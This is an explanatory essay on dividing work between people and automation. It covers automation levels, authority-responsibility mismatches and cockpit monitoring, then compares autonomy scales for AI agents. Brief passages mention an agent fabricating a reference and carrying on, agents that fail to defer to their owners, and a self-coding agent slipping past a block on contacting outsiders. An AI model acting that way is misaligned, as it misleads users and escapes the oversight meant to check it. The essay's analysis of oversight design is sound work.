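The 1951 list puts each ability on one side or the other, but a person and a machine can also share a function to different degrees. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how automated the control of remotely operated undersea vehicles should be and proposed a ten-level scale that became the model for many later ones. At level 1 the person decides without help. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she stops it in time. At level 7 it acts and then tells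 her what it did. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell her.

This scale grades how much say the person keeps over a decision, and how much she learns about it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a separate level of automation for each stage rather than a single overall level. A forward collision warning, for instance, is highly automated in the first two stages, where the car detects the obstacle and works out that a collision is likely, but has little automation in the last two, where the driver decides what to do and brakes.

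Automatic emergency braking is highly automated in all four stages, yet a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at SAE Level 0. These results are compatible because the profile describes the machine's share of one function when it acts, while the SAE level describes the driver's role over a whole stretch of road.

Neither scale would reliably separate SAE Level 2 from Level 3. When the car ahead slows down, the commuter's highway assistance and her traffic-jam feature both detect it, decide to brake, and brake, and she can override either one. The two features could easily get the same grades, although she may read her email only while the traffic-jam feature is on. The scales don't grade ability either. A collision warning that missed half of all stopped vehicles would get the same grades as one that missed almost none.

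### Starting from who has to answer

Researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project that built highly automated cars and trucks around 2010, brought responsibility into the choice. They distinguished four things that a person or a machine can have:

- **Ability:** the skill and means to do a task, including enough time. This is close to what earlier sections call capability.
- **Authority:** permission to do the task.
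- **Control:** actual influence over what happens.
- **Responsibility:** the duty to do the task properly, and to answer for the outcome afterwards. Where a machine has control, this falls on the people behind it.

Their rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that did all the driving while its driver kept all the responsibility would be an extreme violation.

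The researchers deliberately broke the rule once. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, their system could brake without her, but the law at the time required that she be able to override it. She therefore kept an authority that she lacked the ability to use well.

Aviation researchers have studied one violation, the *authority-responsibility mismatch*, in which one party carries out a task and another has to answer for the outcome. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit the idea to a 1985 paper by Woods. They note that a mismatch creates work, because whoever is responsible has to find out what the other party is doing, monitor it and perhaps intervene.

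*Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), by Feigh and Pritchett, explains why designers overlook *teamwork*, the work that exists only because a job has been divided. It distinguishes this from *taskwork*, which has to be done however the job is divided. Each party must be able to perform every function it is assigned, and all of them together, including the teamwork. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, lists eight issues to measure, including workload, badly timed interruptions, and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

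Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller to see how much monitoring is created by mismatches between authority and responsibility. They divided the work into eight groups of tasks, such as speed control, and combined five ways of dividing authority between the controller and the crews with five ways of dividing responsibility. Authority and responsibility matched completely in only five of the 25 resulting allocations.

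The total load on the controller and the crews depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority. A designer who looked only at who carried out the tasks would therefore have underestimated the work. The monitoring was also uneven, and in one allocation the controller had to do a lot of it at three separate moments.

The simulation can't show that mismatches create monitoring in real life, because the program automatically added a monitoring action whenever it found a mismatch. A real controller might be too busy to monitor, in which case the mismatch would create a gap in monitoring instead of extra work. The simulated controllers and crews also never made errors or reacted late, so the results probably understate the difficulty.

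Pritchett, who worked on all of these aviation papers, told a 2026 conference that mismatches are built into American flight rules. The pilot in command remains legally responsible for the flight however much of the flying the automation does. According to Aerospace America, she said that a pilot can delegate authority to automation but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

That is true of aviation law, but not of automation in general. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, will make a company responsible for how a car drives while an authorised feature is on. A designer can therefore fix a mismatch by returning the task to the person responsible for it, or a legislator can fix it by making whoever does the task responsible.

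### Noticing a stopped vehicle

Suppose a designer planning a motorway feature has to decide who should notice and respond to a stopped vehicle ahead. She begins with the 1951 list and divides the function into parts. She assigns the machine the routine work of watching the road for hours. She assigns the driver the tasks of recognising a distant shape as a vehicle, which requires perceiving a pattern, and judging whether it is in the lane or on the shoulder. Braking quickly goes to the machine.

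This division would be useless on a motorway. The driver can't recognise a shape on a road that only the machine is monitoring, and the time she takes to tell it to brake would waste its fast reactions.

A modern designer would measure the whole function instead. Suppose the designer finds, to use invented figures, that the system misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000 and a person driving the car misses one in 1,000. The system is ten times better, so on ability alone it should be the one to detect stopped vehicles. The designer might keep the driver as a supervisor to catch the vehicles the system misses, but a driver whose attention drifts may catch only half of them.

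| Arrangement | System misses | Driver misses | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | Not used | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| System alone | 1 in 10,000 | Not used | 1 in 10,000 |
| System drives, driver supervises | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Driver drives, with emergency braking as a backup | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The arrangements in the last two rows use the same sensors and the same driver, but the last one is 500 times better. Dekker and Woods's objection explains the difference, because the driver's ability depends on the job the designer gives her. The last arrangement also follows the 1951 advice that machines should monitor people.

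The real gap would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the driver's misses are unrelated to the system's, and fog could hide the same vehicle from both. The last arrangement also leaves the driver with all the work the feature was supposed to take over.

If the designer starts from responsibility instead, she asks who will have to answer when nobody notices the vehicle. With a Level 2 feature, that is mainly the driver. The system controls the speed, but the driver answers for the result. This authority-responsibility mismatch creates a need for monitoring, which SAE calls *supervision*. The designer then has to check whether the driver can do that monitoring, and in this example the driver fails half the time.

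Judged by ability, this Level 2 arrangement is better than letting the system drive alone, because even a poor supervisor halves the number of missed vehicles. But it is a bad arrangement when judged by responsibility, because the driver has to answer for a detector that is better than she is and whose mistakes she often can't catch. An employee who has to approve an AI agent's code is in a similar position if the agent finds bugs more reliably than she does.

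A designer who cared only about preventing collisions would keep the driver as supervisor, while one who cared only about fairness to the driver would make the feature Level 3 or 4, under a law that held the company responsible. The nsecond designer might accept twice as many missed vehicles. It is probably better to have the driver drive, with the system as a backup, until the system is good enough to work without her. But the driver would then lose some convenience, and the carmaker would give up a product it could sell today.

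The methods can also disagree when the person has the greater ability. Almost anyone walking beside the Eiheiji shuttle would have noticed the bicycle it hit, so a comparison of abilities would have put a person in charge of watching the path. The operator gave the task to the shuttle and accepted responsibility for the service. That removed the mismatch but didn't improve the camera's ability to recognise a bicycle. This is why the HAVEit rule includes ability as well as authority and responsibility.

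### Choosing by ability and recording by role

These examples suggest that a designer can use a system's abilities as evidence when deciding who should do what, and that the assigned roles record her decision. A lower miss rate would give her a better reason to release the driver from supervising, but the driver's recorded role would stay the same until she made that change.

Designers consider ability when they choose who should do a task, but they also consider cost, the law and the skills that people need to keep. BMW, for example, dropped its Level 3 feature for commercial reasons.

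When a scale records assigned roles, ability matters only because each role requires a minimum level of it. Measurements can show that a system falls below the minimum for its role, but the designer still has to choose whether to improve the system or change the role.

The hardest case is a car that changes the allocation during the trip. *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation* describes a "mediator" that measures the current abilities of the driver and the automation and distributes control between them accordingly. The software then chooses the allocation repeatedly on the road, instead of the designer settling it before the car is sold. A driver who looks drowsy might lose some control she had a minute earlier.

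A fixed record can still work if the driver's basic duty stays the same. At Level 3 she remains the fallback however the mediator shares out the steering, so she knows she has to be ready to take over. The record fails if the mediator can also decide whether she must watch the road, because the car would then be switching between features at different levels. An AI agent that asks for approval only when it is unsure of a step raises a similar problem, because the user has to know beforehand whether she is also responsible for checking the steps it doesn't ask about.

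## Dividing supervision between two people: pilot flying and pilot monitoring

Airline crews also change roles, sometimes during a flight, but they announce each change aloud. At any moment, one of the two pilots is the *pilot flying*, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the *pilot monitoring*, who watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, points out deviations and intervenes if necessary.

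These roles are separate from rank. The captain commands the aircraft and the first officer is second in command, but they usually swap roles between flights, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The captain remains responsible for final decisions in either role, so on about half of all flights the first officer has to supervise the person in charge.

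Rank still affects some assignments. The captain normally taxis, because on most airliners only the captain's seat has a control for steering on the ground. Some airlines also require the captain to fly take-offs and landings in bad weather.

### What each pilot does

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the duties in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), its guidance to airlines. The pilot flying manages the flight path at all times. When the autopilot is on, both pilots still have duties. The pilot flying manages the autopilot, and the pilot monitoring watches both the autopilot and the pilot flying.

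If the pilot flying needs to do something distracting, they should hand over control and become the pilot monitoring. One pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they briefly review what the aircraft is doing, so neither has to work out from the controls who is flying. The Gothenburg drivers who thought their car had returned to Level 2 had no such spoken exchange.

Monitoring also includes specific actions. An earlier edition of the guidance, FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), gives an example for the moments after an MD-80 airliner touches down:

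| Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|
| Moves the throttles to idle | Checks that the lever for the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) moves by itself. If it doesn't, calls "No spoilers" and moves it |
| Reverses the engines' thrust, steers and brakes | Checks the reversers, reports their status and warns if thrust exceeds the limit |
| Reduces reverse thrust to idle by 60 knots | Calls "80 knots" as the aircraft slows |

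A call such as "80 knots" is due on every landing, so if it doesn't come, the pilot flying has reason to suspect that nobody is watching the speed.

### From remark to takeover

In the FAA's example, an aircraft is slightly too high as it approaches the runway. The pilot monitoring says "1-dot high", referring to a mark on the instrument that shows the correct descent path. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring may say "I have control, going around", take over and abandon the landing.

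The two-challenge rule also helps when the pilot flying is incapacitated without obvious signs. The FAA wants each airline to decide in advance how large a deviation requires a callout, which words to use and when to take over. A first officer can then follow a procedure instead of making a personal judgement about the captain. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists a similar sequence, "Probe, Alert, Challenge, Emergency", in *Monitoring Matters* (2013).

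The CAA also describes a takeover near Bournemouth in 2007. A Boeing 737's automatic throttle disconnected during the approach, and a red warning light flashed for about a minute without either pilot noticing. The captain, who was monitoring, then saw that the speed had fallen to 125 knots, ten below the selected speed. He called "speed", took control and abandoned the landing. The aircraft pitched up too far and stalled, but the crew recovered and landed safely on a second approach.

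The captain had missed the warning light but noticed its consequence while there was still time to recover. He also had the authority to take over after one word. A first officer might have found it harder to take over, which is a good reason to write the takeover rule down.

### Why "pilot not flying" became "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA changed the term to "pilot monitoring" in its guidance, because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they were doing. Airline manuals had clearly assigned this pilot paperwork, passenger announcements and the operation of the landing gear and flaps, but had seldom spelled out monitoring duties.

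The FAA also told airlines to look for tasks that interfered with monitoring. One airline had required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when new altitude instructions were likely. It dropped the requirement. Another had required a radio call to the company after landing. First officers making the call were not fully watching where the captain taxied, and some aircraft entered runways they should have stayed off. The airline told crews to make the call only when necessary, and normally only after crossing all active runways.

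Other suggested procedures added monitoring where lapses were common. One was for both pilots to concentrate on the relevant instruments during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent, with one of them also looking outside for traffic in clear weather. A NASA study of incident reports had found that three-quarters of monitoring errors occurred while aircraft were climbing, descending or approaching to land.

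The FAA's 2017 guidance is voluntary but incorporates monitoring requirements from the binding rules for American airlines. It recommends that airlines train pilots to recognise when a colleague is losing control of the flight path or has stopped monitoring properly, and let them practise intervening with different degrees of assertiveness.

In 1994, the NTSB proposed that during simulator training the pilot flying should deliberately make a mistake for the pilot monitoring to catch. Otherwise, a trainee paired with an excellent pilot might never practise challenging a mistake. The Board accepted that deliberate errors could teach bad habits but thought the exercise was worth that risk.

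Fourteen years after the role was renamed "pilot monitoring," the FAA reported that airlines' manuals still did not always make the two roles clear.

### Monitoring in 37 accidents

The NTSB's 1994 review began with 293 accidents involving U.S. airlines from 1978 to 1990. The Board had done major investigations of 75 of them and had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37 of those. Its researchers identified 302 errors in these 37 accidents.

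In 31 of the 37 accidents (84%), at least one crew member failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error. There were 70 such failures, and in 53 of them the Board considered the colleague's error a cause of the accident.

The 84% figure is not the rate at which monitoring fails. When a monitor catches a serious error, there is usually no accident to investigate, so the review left out most of the successes. The records also could not show whether a monitor who said nothing had missed the error or noticed it.

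The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents (81%), although captains fly only about half of all flights. Factors such as bad weather or errors made while taxiing explained some of this difference, so the Board set aside 22 accidents in which circumstances might have favoured having the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

The Board drew no conclusion from this pattern. If captains fly half the time, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 270 samples of 15. But captains may fly more often than that. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports that captains flew 37 of 60 ordinary flights. At that rate, the chance is about one in 28, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

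Even if the excess is real, it could be because first officers are reluctant to challenge captains or because captains make worse decisions while they are also flying. The Board cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying.

The types of error that went unchallenged give some support to the idea that crew members were reluctant to speak up. They failed to challenge 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing a badly flown approach, but only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. A skipped checklist is easier to point out because it is plainly a mistake, whereas questioning a decision can seem like questioning the captain's authority. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were failures to act. These are hard to challenge because there may be no obvious moment to speak,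 and the first officer can keep hoping that the captain will act.

Pilots can also stay silent after an incorrect order. GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. After the wind suddenly changed direction, the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order, and the first officer did not question it.

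### Monitoring on 60 ordinary flights

Accident records leave out flights that ended safely, so Dismukes and Berman looked at normal operations. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, and crews corrected only 18% of them.

The share corrected by the other pilot depended on both role and rank:

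| Who deviated | Who could catch it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| First officer, flying | Captain, monitoring | 27.9% |
| Captain, flying | First officer, monitoring | 12.1% |
| Captain, monitoring | First officer, flying | 8.5% |
| First officer, monitoring | Captain, flying | 6.2% |

When monitoring, captains caught more than twice as many deviations as first officers did, but when flying, they caught no more. That makes it less likely that captains were simply more observant. First officers may have noticed about as many deviations but mentioned fewer of them, although the observations could not distinguish deviations a pilot missed from those a pilot noticed but did not mention.

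Pilots of both ranks also caught more deviations when they were assigned to monitor. Part of this difference probably comes from the kinds of deviation involved, because a colleague's failure to check something is harder to see than a wrong turn.

The 18% figure makes crews look more careless than they were. Many of the deviations were trivial, and 137 were late or missing "1,000 feet to go" calls, for which a chime gives the same alert. On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. They estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities. Earlier studies that counted errors differently found that crews caught 36% of errors on airline flights and 63% in a simulator. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could check his notes against a second set.

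The more serious lapses included 11 *unstabilised* approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, path or settings were outside the airline's limits. In eight of them, the crew continued past the point where the rules required them to abandon the landing. All eight aircraft became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet. No monitoring pilot in the 11 approaches said how far off the aircraft was, for example "twenty knots fast". The airlines did not require such a call, but Dismukes and Berman recommend that they do.

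### What carries over, and what doesn't

Putting two people in a cockpit doesn't guarantee that one of them is monitoring. The CAA describes a 1995 accident in which an airliner's landing gear failed to lock on approach to Palmerston North, New Zealand. The captain gave the first officer the emergency checklist and said he would keep an eye on the aircraft. Helping with the checklist then distracted him, and neither pilot called out the altitude again. The aircraft hit the ground, killing four people. The airline's procedures allowed the pilots to work separately like this, but also offered an option in which the first officer kept checking the altitude.

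A designer who assigns supervision should therefore name the supervisor, list what that person must do and keep them free of competing tasks. If the supervisor is junior to the person they supervise, the designer should also specify when to object and when to take over. The cockpit evidence suggests that such rules are necessary but may not be enough. The airlines Berman observed had written procedures, yet their first officers caught only about one in eight of their captains' deviations.

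The arrangement also depends on conditions that are rare outside aviation. Both pilots are trained to do each other's job, and because they swap roles, each regularly practises the work they supervise. They sit side by side with access to the same information, and either can take control within seconds. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature usually has no training in supervision and no colleague to notice when her attention drifts.

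Someone overseeing an AI agent may be even further from meeting these conditions, since she might be unable to do the agent's work herself or might see it only after it is finished. She may also have no equivalent of the descent path to check the work against. A pilot can say "1-dot high" because the crew agreed on a path before the approach and an instrument shows the distance from it. For an agent rewriting a program or researching a purchase, somebody would first have to define what counts as a deviation.

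## What existing agent scales sort by

Since 2023, researchers, companies and public bodies have published many scales for AI agents, most with five or six levels. Several cite J3016 as a model, but it is easy to copy its numbering without copying what the numbers mean. Four questions help to tell how close a scale comes:

1. Does the level depend on who does what, or on something else, such as the agent's skill?
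2. Does it apply to one way of using the agent, or to the whole product?
3. Does it describe an arrangement, or rank agents as better or riskier?
4. Does a designer set it, or does a tester measure it?

J3016's levels depend on roles and, at the top of the scale, on operating conditions. The designer assigns a level to each feature separately, and the levels describe features rather than rank them.

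### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to J3016. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and argues that developers can set the level of autonomy independently of what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

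They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

In their running example, the model, tools and computer stay the same and only the user's role changes. The user asks the agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

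| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | She plans the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and offers code completions |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. She can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for her advice. She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
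| L4 | Approver | The agent needs her only for things such as a password or a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone. She can read its logs and shut it down, but do nothing else |

The step from L3 to L4 is the hardest to see. An L3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the final report, while an L4 agent decides on a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

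On the four questions, this scale mostly matches J3016. The level depends on the user's role, the developer chooses it, and Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply make a better agent. The example also shows that one agent can operate at five levels, so the level describes the arrangement between user and agent rather than the product. Their list of example systems blurs this a little by giving each product one level, such as L1 for Microsoft Copilot and L4 for the coding agent Devin, although a product that lets its user choose between approving every step and approving none would need two levels.

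### Failures that nobody has the job of noticing

J3016 specifies separately who performs the task and who performs the fallback. Feng and colleagues don't classify failure handling separately. Their L4 agent calls its user when it reaches a failure it can't resolve, while their L5 agent keeps trying or finds a workaround.

That covers only the failures an agent notices. Suppose the agent invents a reference and carries on. At L2 the user may see the mistake and take over, as in one of the paper's examples. At L4 the user has to approve the report's format, but the level doesn't specify whether she or anyone else should check its sources. It also doesn't specify what state the agent leaves the work in when it stops, which matters a lot if it was halfway through moving a company's records.

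The observer's role is the most ambiguous. If the design relies on her to spot trouble and use the off switch, she is supervising, as a Level 2 driver does. If the agent is safe without her, she is more like a passenger. Feng and colleagues write that good monitoring tools will be critical for knowing when to use the switch, which suggests that somebody should be watching. But both arrangements would be L5, the top of the scale, so some L5 agents could require their users to supervise them while others would not.

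### A test that brings capability back in

A developer may claim any level, so Feng and colleagues also propose a check called *assisted evaluation*. They reject ordinary capability benchmarks for this purpose, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent scales, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on them. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If not, the tester adds the kind of help an L4 user gives, such as approvals, then L3 help, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The tester then assigns a level from a record of the help given.

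Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and the agent completes 65% of the tasks alone, 72% with approvals and 84% with advice. It is therefore L3. If the tester had required only 60%, the same agent would have been L5. It would also become L5 if a better model raised its unaided score to 82%, even if the developer still required it to consult its user. The level therefore depends on how well the agent performs, which the definition of autonomy was supposed to exclude.

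The test can also misjudge an agent whose design is clear. A capable agent that must consult its user before every action fails when there is no user, because it stops at its first request. In the next round the tester grants every request and the agent succeeds, so it seems to be L4, although Feng and colleagues give such an agent as an example of *low* autonomy. A careful tester might see from the record how often the agent asked and choose a lower level, but that level would be based on the agent's design rather than its score.

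An agent that never asks for anything and fails half its tasks causes the opposite problem. Although its user is an observer, the test can't place the agent because later rounds offer help that it has no means of accepting.

The procedure would work better as a check on a level the developer has already declared. If a developer declares L4 but the agent succeeds only with L3 advice, the design gives the user too small a role. J3016 treats capability similarly, as a minimum for each level.

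### Certificates that set a ceiling

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the agent's maximum level for a specific set of tools and a specific environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, because an agent that can now edit a database, for example, may need approval for actions it could not take before.

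A ceiling is useful to a regulator, and to a developer who is connecting several agents. A system made only of L1 agents would make little progress, since all of them would be waiting for instructions. But a user can't learn her present role from a ceiling, because an agent with an L4 certificate may be running at L2, much as a car with Level 4 parking may have no feature switched on. She would need a second label for the mode in use.

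Other organisations have started to use descriptions of roles to rank agents by risk, attaching stricter rules to higher levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. A risk profile from UC Berkeley has a scale from L0 to L5, with users as observers at the top, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*.

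### Skill and autonomy on separate axes

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades capability explicitly and separately from autonomy. Its "Levels of AGI" concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults: "Competent" means at least as good as the median, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Each system gets separate ratings for narrow tasks and for a wide range of tasks.

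These levels explicitly rank systems by what they can do in tests, whether or not anyone has deployed them.

A second scale, by Morris and colleagues, has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but designers and users may still choose a lower one. For example, someone with a fully self-driving car might drive it manually for a licence test or for fun.

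The names describe the AI's part and leave the person's part vague. In "co-equal" collaboration, for example, it is not obvious who has to catch a mistake. The word "consultant" also means the AI here but the user in Feng and colleagues' version. The definition of the top level still includes some ability, since the AI must act in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight and know when to consult them.

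*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a similar split at ExxonMobil. Reviewers grade what an agent can do from C1 to C5, and that grade caps its permitted autonomy, from A1 to A5. They then lower the permitted level if the risk is unacceptable. The permitted levels are nicknamed for the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off.

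Two systems in use at the company show why it rates what a system can do (C) separately from what it is allowed to do (A). One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out whole repairs on its own (C4), but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

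The company could move the first system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability, which is close to how J3016 treats features. The cap is harder to defend, because Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, yet their table restricts the simplest systems to A1, where a person starts every task. An airport people mover does very little reasoning and needs nobody to watch it, but the table would presumably restrict it to A1.

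### Control over the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, sorts agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. At successive levels, the model chooses between two paths, then which tool to run, then whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

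"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risk rises as people give up control, and that nobody should build the top level of its scale. Its most concrete argument is about security. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. A top-level agent writes its own code and may find a way around the block.

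An engineer can apply much of this scale by reading the program, which is an advantage over relying on design intent. But the program's structure doesn't reveal the user's role. One coding agent might run each new script only after an engineer has read it, while another might run hundreds overnight without review. Both write and run code, although Mitchell and colleagues might exclude the first from full autonomy because they also describe that level as acting beyond predefined constraints.

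Their own historical example also depends on a role. In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people whose job was to check discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

### When watching returns near the top

Reavis (2026) deliberately echoes J3016's six levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Jim Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and offers the scale as a draft for discussion. At Level 0 the AI only gives information. A person approves every action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 the agent acts within set limits, such as expenses of up to $1,000, and asks a person about anything beyond them. At Level 4 people watch for anomalies and intervene, possibly around the clock. At Level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for businesses today.

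These are mostly roles, but their order differs from J3016's. Reavis's Level 3 resembles the fallback-ready user's position, because the person waits for the agent to ask. His Level 4 gives somebody the job of watching, which J3016 places below waiting for an alert. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy* likewise puts "human supervisor" above "machine as primary". Both orders make sense as measures of the machine's authority, but a person can't use either to judge how much less attention she can safely pay as the level rises.

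Unlike J3016, Reavis wants software to enforce each level, for example with a gate that holds every action until a person approves it. An auditor could inspect such a gate but not a carmaker's intention. Reavis leaves open whether a system should have a single level or a different one for each kind of action. The example of the commuter's car suggests that the level should vary by action.

### Mixed criteria, and levels from observed behaviour

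Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts agents into levels by a combination of the user's control, the range of the agent's tasks and its access to outside tools. Drawing on British vehicle law, it proposes that users carry more of the liability for harm caused by agents at Levels 1 to 3, and developers more at Levels 4 and 5.

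That works when tasks, tools and the user's lack of control all rise together. The calculator agent that runs unsupervised would rank near the bottom on tasks and tools but near the top on the user's lack of control, so its level would give a court little guidance about who should pay. Interface acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure these levels. It also warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if less control automatically meant less liability.

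*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's 2025 scale, which runs from L0 to L5. An L3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in the study sent email, managed files and ran commands, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, so the researchers placed them at L2.

J3016 requires a similar ability at Level 3, as a minimum for a role that the designer has already assigned. A car that failed to recognize its own limits would still be a Level 3 car, but a defective one. On Mirsky's scale, an agent with the same failure would drop to L2. That rating describes the agent but doesn't show whether anyone had told its owner to keep watching.

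| Scale | What the level depends on | What it applies to | Describes or ranks | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Roles, and conditions at the top | One feature | Describes | Design |
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | One arrangement, though certificates cover the whole agent | Describes, but certificates set a ceiling | Design, but the proposed check is a test |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Skill compared with people | One AI system | Ranks | Test |
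| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Style of interaction | One use of a system | Describes, and lists risks | Choice by designers and users |
| Zheng and colleagues, permitted autonomy | Human role, scope and reversibility | One deployment | Ranks by delegated authority | Risk review, capped by capability |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Model's control over the program | One program | Ranks by risk | Design, visible in the code |
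| Reavis | Approval, limits and monitoring | Undecided | Ranks, to set controls | Design, enforced by software |
| Interface | User's control, range of tasks and access | Whole agent | Ranks, to allocate liability | Undecided |
| Mirsky, in *Agents of Chaos* | Independence and awareness of limits | Whole agent | Ranks | Observed behaviour |

### The case for sorting by what an agent can do

An agent's role doesn't show whether it can move money or only add up numbers. That may be the most important thing for a company to know when deciding which of its agents to worry about.

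*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper for Singapore's government technology agency, argues for classifying agents by the actions they can take by themselves, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements. This is narrower than capability as defined earlier, because it leaves out how reliably the agent acts. The paper gives three reasons for this approach. First, listing actions is more practical than listing tools, since many search tools do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. Second, an organisation can give extra scrutiny only to the agents with more dangerous powers. Third, people without technical training understand a risk more easily when it comes from an action.

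Feng and colleagues make perhaps the best argument for this side, although they use it to support certificates. Under their safety policies, some AI companies check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone, such as earning its own revenue. Suppose an L5 agent can, while an L4 agent fails because it has to wait for an approval. The L4 agent would count as safer under such a policy, even though a user could let it finish the task by clicking once to approve.

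That click may add little safety. If an agent proposes 1,000 payments a month and ten are wrong, an approver who catches half the errors lets five through. An approver who accepts everything without reading lets all ten through, so for her company L4 is no safer than L5. Removing the agent's access to payments would prevent all ten, however attentive the approver is.

Capability thresholds also suit a company deciding whether to release a model, because it can't know what roles every customer will choose. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI use such thresholds in their safety policies. The paper itself proposes measuring how agents behave over time, and objects that Feng and colleagues reduce autonomy to a decision about the user interface.

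That objection is fair if the aim is to study agents, but it doesn't help someone using one, who may know that the agent can make payments but not whether she has to check them. Roles can also change the risk when the agent's powers stay the same. If ExxonMobil's data agent only gave advice, an engineer could reject a mistaken repair, whereas the same mistake by an unsupervised agent might corrupt other data before anyone saw it.

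Some recent scales report the two kinds of information separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five user roles and adds a second scale for what the agent can reach. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, because approving a payment doesn't make it easier to reverse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts research systems into six levels by how much people intervene, and recommends that developers report capability, reliability and risk separately.

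## Building an agent scale from roles

J3016's five questions can be adapted to AI agents by asking who carries out the work, who checks it and who deals with failure. The scale below is an untested illustration derived from those questions, not an existing standard. Its six categories are labeled R0 to R5, with R for "role", to distinguish them from SAE's levels.

### One mode in a stated domain

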